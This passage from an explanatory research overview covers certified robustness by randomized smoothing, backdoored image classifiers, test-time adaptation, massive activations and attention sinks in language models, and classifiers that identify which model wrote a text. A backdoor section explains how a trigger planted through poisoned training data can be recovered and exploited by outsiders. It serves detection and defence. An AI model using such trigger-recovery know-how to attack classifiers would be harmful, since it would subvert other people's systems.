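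The method saves training but makes certification slow. Each certificate on ImageNet took 10,000 noisy copies, and every copy had to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then the classifier. The team gives a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, in batches of 32. One certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each copy. Perhaps for this reason, the team certified only 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

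### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.5 covers only very small changes. A sticker of 30 by 30 pixels that shifts each colour value by half its range changes the picture by an L2 distance of about 26. Rotating or cropping a picture can also change it by far more than 0.5, even though a person would see the same object. The certificate therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can make visible changes.

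The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image, so a company that runs its original classifier once per image, without noise, doesn't get it. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a smoothed classifier can give a wrong answer with a large certified radius. This is why researchers report certified accuracy and not just the average radius.

A certificate also has a small chance of being false, because it is based on a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives the usual rate as below 0.1% but describes even that as unacceptable for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate requires more noisy copies, and certification already needs thousands per image. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a certificate without sampling. It scales this approach to billions of parameters.

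Smoothing also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues' system correctly classified 82.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures at noise level σ = 0.25, but only 60.0% at σ = 1.0. The best figures in the table come from different noise levels, so no single version achieves them all. For example, the version with 71.1% at radius 0.5 has 0% at radius 1.0.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

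*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Chenhao Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) is a recent attempt to remove that last trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. One smoothed network selects the level, with a certificate that the selection stays the same for nearby images, and a second classifies the image at that level. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. (Chenhao Sun, at ETH Zurich, is a different researcher from Mingjie Sun.)

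They built their system on Carlini and colleagues' method, which was still a standard baseline three years after it appeared. On ImageNet, the new system had a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In their tests, the older method had 64.4% and 0% at the same radii with the noise level σ fixed at 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with σ fixed at 1.0. One system can now cover the whole range of radii, but a fixed noise level still does better when the radius that matters is known.

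Another problem is that denoised images differ from the clean ones a classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch and notes that errors build up when a diffusion model denoises in many steps.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computing time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with Cohen and colleagues' procedure takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote directly, then calibrates the predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.

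*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, measured as the sum of absolute changes to the input, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it approximates the network near each input with a linear function, a step Cohen's theorem doesn't need. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a different kind of guarantee, so the two percentages can't safely be compared.

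### Backdoors

Smoothing also proved useful for inspecting sabotaged classifiers. An attacker who tampers with the training data can give a classifier a backdoor. The classifier then works normally unless an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Many researchers assumed that only someone who knew the trigger could exploit the backdoor.

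*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed that people who don't know a sabotaged classifier's secret trigger can still exploit it. The changes that fool an ordinary network look like random specks, but those that fool a smoothed one look like features of another class. If the classifier has been sabotaged, they often include patches in the trigger's colours. An outsider can use these patches to find patterns that work as well as the secret trigger, and a defender can use them to spot the sabotage without seeing the training data. In a test with small groups, five volunteers using this method correctly judged 89% of classifiers as sabotaged or clean, compared with 68% for a group without smoothing and 52% for a group given maps of the pixels that mattered most.

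*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) shows how to recover a working trigger pattern from only one clean image. On four sabotaged classifiers, the recovered patterns triggered the backdoor 88% to nearly 100% of the time, while three earlier recovery methods never exceeded 44% when given one image. A recovered pattern worked on other images only if the search had aimed at the attacker's chosen class, so checking this also identifies that class. Both methods handle only triggers that are small patches, not colour filters or warping of the whole image.

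### Adapting to new data

Data can also change without an attacker, for example when a camera produces grainier pictures. Test-time adaptation adjusts some of a model's weights as new, unlabeled images arrive. TENT, a popular method, adjusts them to make the model more confident in its predictions.

Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, found that the right adjustment depends on the loss, the measure of error that the original training minimised. Many losses have the form F(h) − y·h, where h is the model's output and y is the correct label. For a well-trained model, y is close to ∇F(h), the gradient of F, which can be computed without labels. Replacing y with this gradient gives the adaptation loss F(h) − ∇F(h)·h. This is the same as TENT's rule when the training loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, but differs for other losses. A model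 trained with a newer loss on photographed house numbers had an error of 28.33% on handwritten digits. TENT's rule cut this to 14.28%, and the paper's rule cut it to 10.73%.

Without labels, it is also hard to know whether adaptation has worked. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie on a line. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line, and measuring it requires no labels. Researchers can therefore use agreement to estimate accuracy on the new data, but the pattern does not hold for some changes, such as added noise.

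Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adapting models to new data restores the linear relationship between their accuracy on the old data and on the new data, and does the same for agreement between models. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 11.99 to 2.34 percentage points. This is probably because, inside an adapted model, the new data differ from the old mainly in scale. Theory predicts a straight line in that case for simple classifiers, but the team had no full proof for deep networks.

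## Language models: massive activations and recognisable outputs

Some activations in a language model are much larger than others, and Wanda relies on this difference. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu studied the largest ones. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state.

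Their main example is LLaMA2-7B. For a short sentence, its hidden state at a middle layer has about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four are massive, and the team measured them at 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest activation can exceed 15,000.

### Where they appear

Massive activations always occur in the same few features (columns of the hidden state) of a given model, but the tokens at which they occur differ between models.

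| Model | Two largest | Median | Features | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and fade in the last two layers. The chat-tuned versions mostly have them in the same places, with similar values.

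Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022 and which helped to motivate Wanda. An outlier feature is a dimension of the hidden state that has large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one dimension and one token. Using Dettmers's criteria, the team found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations.

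### Four values the model cannot lose

To test whether massive activations matter, the team changed them only in the hidden state where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would score roughly 40%, so the model did no better than chance. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

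The team then replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts, and accuracy was 68.94%. Because the averages contain no information about the particular text, this result shows that the model needs the values to be present but does not need them to vary with the input. In this respect they resemble a bias, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

### How a constant attracts attention

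Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and in each head every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives a score s_i for each. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function

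p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed that language models put much of this attention on the first token, whatever it means. They called such a token an attention sink.

In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks are the tokens with massive activations, so the first full stop is also a sink. The team traced this to normalisation, which rescales each token's row before it reaches the attention heads. LLaMA2 divides the row by its root mean square, √(Σx²/4096), where 4,096 is the number of features. The ratios 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are almost the same, so each pair probably belongs to one token. If so, the root mean square is about 48 for the token with the larger pair and 15 for the other. After the division, both rows are about 55 and 33 in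 the two massive features and close to zero elsewhere. Because their rows are now nearly identical, the two unrelated tokens get nearly identical keys and values.

Most scores between ordinary tokens are negative in these layers, while the scores for the two sinks are slightly positive. Because softmax is exponential, a small difference in scores has a large effect on attention. If one token scores 1 and 99 others score −4, the first gets 60% of the attention.

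The team split each head's output into the parts from the sinks and from all other tokens. The sinks' part was nearly the same at every position and for different sentences. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to add a constant to the output of attention, because the standard design provides no other way to add one.

### Adding the bias directly

If that explanation is right, a model with a built-in constant shouldn't need massive activations. The team gave each head an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, both learned in training and independent of the text:

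Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key. In effect, every head gets one extra token to attend to. The team trained three small GPT-2 models: one with this change, a standard one, and one with a learned token at the start of every text. All three predicted text equally well, but only the model with k′ and v′ had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to k′.

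Three simpler changes failed, including adding v′ to the output without a matching key. This suggests that a constant alone was not enough and that the model also required a key to attend to. The team had limited computing power, so it ran all these experiments only on small GPT-2 models, each trained on about two billion tokens.

The team also found massive activations in many vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. Some of these models have extra learned tokens called registers, which also seem to supply constant values. Replacing every register's values with averages over 10,000 images left the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet at 87.0%. The designers of registers had thought they collected information about the whole image.

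### Do all models need them?

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models. Replacing massive activations with their averages was harmless in nearly all of them, which supports the claim that the values are constant. But setting them to zero severely damaged only some models. It raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, while GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 hardly changed. The perplexity of Gemma-3-12B, a newer Google model, rose only from 5.49 to 5.52. The team found no reliable way to predict which models would be affected.

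The GPT-2 result weakens the evidence from k′ and v′, since it suggests that Sun's team removed massive activations from a kind of model that could work without them anyway. Owen and colleagues confirmed that k′ and v′ shrink the largest activations in GPT-2, but the model then did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,416 without k′ and v′ and 1,512 with them. Owen and colleagues counted this as a failure. The median also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest value was only about 490 times the median, which is below the definition's threshold, but k′ and v′ clearly did not remove the extreme values.

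Extreme activations cause problems when engineers store them in compact number formats. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation in which Gemma 3's activations exceeded 65,536, roughly the maximum of a common 16-bit format, and produced infinities.

### Separating massive activations from sinks

The 2024 paper also claimed that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on their tokens. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) by training seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing one part of the design or training at a time. (Shangwen Sun, at New York University, is a different researcher from Mingjie Sun.) In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

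| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Trained only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A standard model normalises the input to each block of computation but adds the block's output to the hidden state without normalising it, so a huge value persists through later layers. Normalising the output as well made the largest activation about seven times smaller and left attention sinks almost unchanged. Dynamic Tanh, which Xinlei Chen and Liu helped to develop, limits each number separately. Using it made sinks more common but reduced the largest activation to 153. Training only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context made sinks much rarer and the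 largest activation ten times larger.

Attention sinks and massive activations can therefore each occur without the other. Sinks in standard models still seem to form through the steps that Mingjie Sun's team described, but they form differently in a model trained without massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also support the interpretation of massive activations as constants, describing them as "implicit parameters".

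They also trace the large values in LLaMA2-7B to an early feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and multiplies two projections of the same input. For a few features, the output is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the token's normalised row, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large number. Tokens whose rows point along s get very large values in these features. The features share almost the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. A late block then cancels these values by adding values of the opposite sign.

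The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention changes it in the same way regardless of the text and pushes it towards s. More than 99% of the tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Mingjie Sun's team had suggested that models favour the first token because every later token can attend to it. The newer explanation is more specific, and the team supports it with measurements.

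This work appeared at ICML 2026 as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*. Two other papers at the conference address the same question. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that attention sinks and massive activations together stop tokens from mixing too much, with sinks limiting mixing among ordinary tokens and massive activations limiting it between ordinary tokens and sinks. In its experiments, removing the sink token's value vector also restored sinks in a model that had lost its massive activations.

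*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to one layer in each model, where normalisation and the feed-forward weights produce them jointly. It treats their constancy partly as a defect, because the affected token's representation barely changes in later layers. A method that reduces this rigidity weakened attention sinks and improved instruction following and mathematical reasoning, which suggests that the constancy is not purely useful.

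### Gates in newer models

A different design lets each head reduce its own output. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply a head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When nothing in the context is relevant to a head, it can contribute almost nothing without directing its attention to a sink.

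The team, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen group, tested this on models with 15 billion parameters. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also improved from 6.03 to 5.76. When the team put the gate on the values instead, the largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This was earlier evidence that attention sinks can exist without massive activations.

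Shangwen Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result with gates on head outputs, and found that sinks remain when the gates ignore the current context. Sinks therefore seem to be a makeshift way of reducing a head's output, which a fixed bias could not do alone. Qiu and colleagues released their models, which they describe as the first without attention sinks. A gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test and an ungated one scored 31.7, after both had their context extended to 128,000 tokens.

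### Massive values in queries and keys

Sun is also the fourth of eight authors on a related paper, *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025). It lists Sun at Carnegie Mellon with the same e-mail name as Sun's other papers from there, so this is the same person. The "massive values" are features of the queries and keys whose size, taken over all tokens, is more than five times the average in their attention head. They are whole columns of the query and key matrices, so they are more like outlier features than massive activations.

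The team replaced these values with averages while the model read its prompt. Llama3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 4.0%, but its accuracy on questions about which country a city is in fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Disrupting other values made almost no difference. The team concluded that massive values help a model more with using information in the prompt than with recalling facts from training.

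The evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than merely failing to understand the reviews.

### Recognising a model by its writing

Sun's next paper with Kolter and Liu, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is about the text that models produce. The researchers gave the same prompts to several models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. They adapted the idea from work by Liu and Kaiming He, who had shown that a network can identify which large collection a photograph comes from.

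The five main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The team trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Distinguishing four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was harder, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate test on four smaller models, a classifier trained on one set of prompts was still right 92.4% of the time on responses to prompts from real users.

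To find out what gives a model away, the team altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy, five models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
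| Summarised | 58.1% |

Word choice accounts for much of what makes each model's output recognisable. A classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" much less than the other models. ChatGPT also used more headings and bold text. Newer models have replaced all five models, so these habits may no longer apply.

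Translation removes the original words, so the classifier's high accuracy on translated responses shows that the models' responses also differ in content. But paraphrases and translations can keep the order and layout of a response, so meaning may not explain all of the remaining signal. The team also retrained the classifier each time, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary responses would recognise a paraphrase.

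### Training on model-written text

Companies often train new models on text that other models wrote. Sun and colleagues tested how this affects a model's style. When they fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A model can therefore inherit much of its recognisable style from the model that wrote its training data, and developers who train on the same source may end up with models that sound alike.

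The classifier could also help detect distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The team left one model out of the classifier's training, then had the classifier assign that model's responses to one of the others. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of model-written text. But the classifier has no "none of these" option, so it must pick one of the models it was trained on even if the resemblance is slight. Two models can also produce similar text because they were trained on similar sources, so a match may be a reason to investigate but does not prove distillation.

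*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) addresses a narrower question, using statistical tests to check whether two sets of outputs came from the same model. A customer could use such a test to find out whether an online service is running the model it advertises. The test requires samples from the advertised model, but no classifier that chooses from a fixed list of models.
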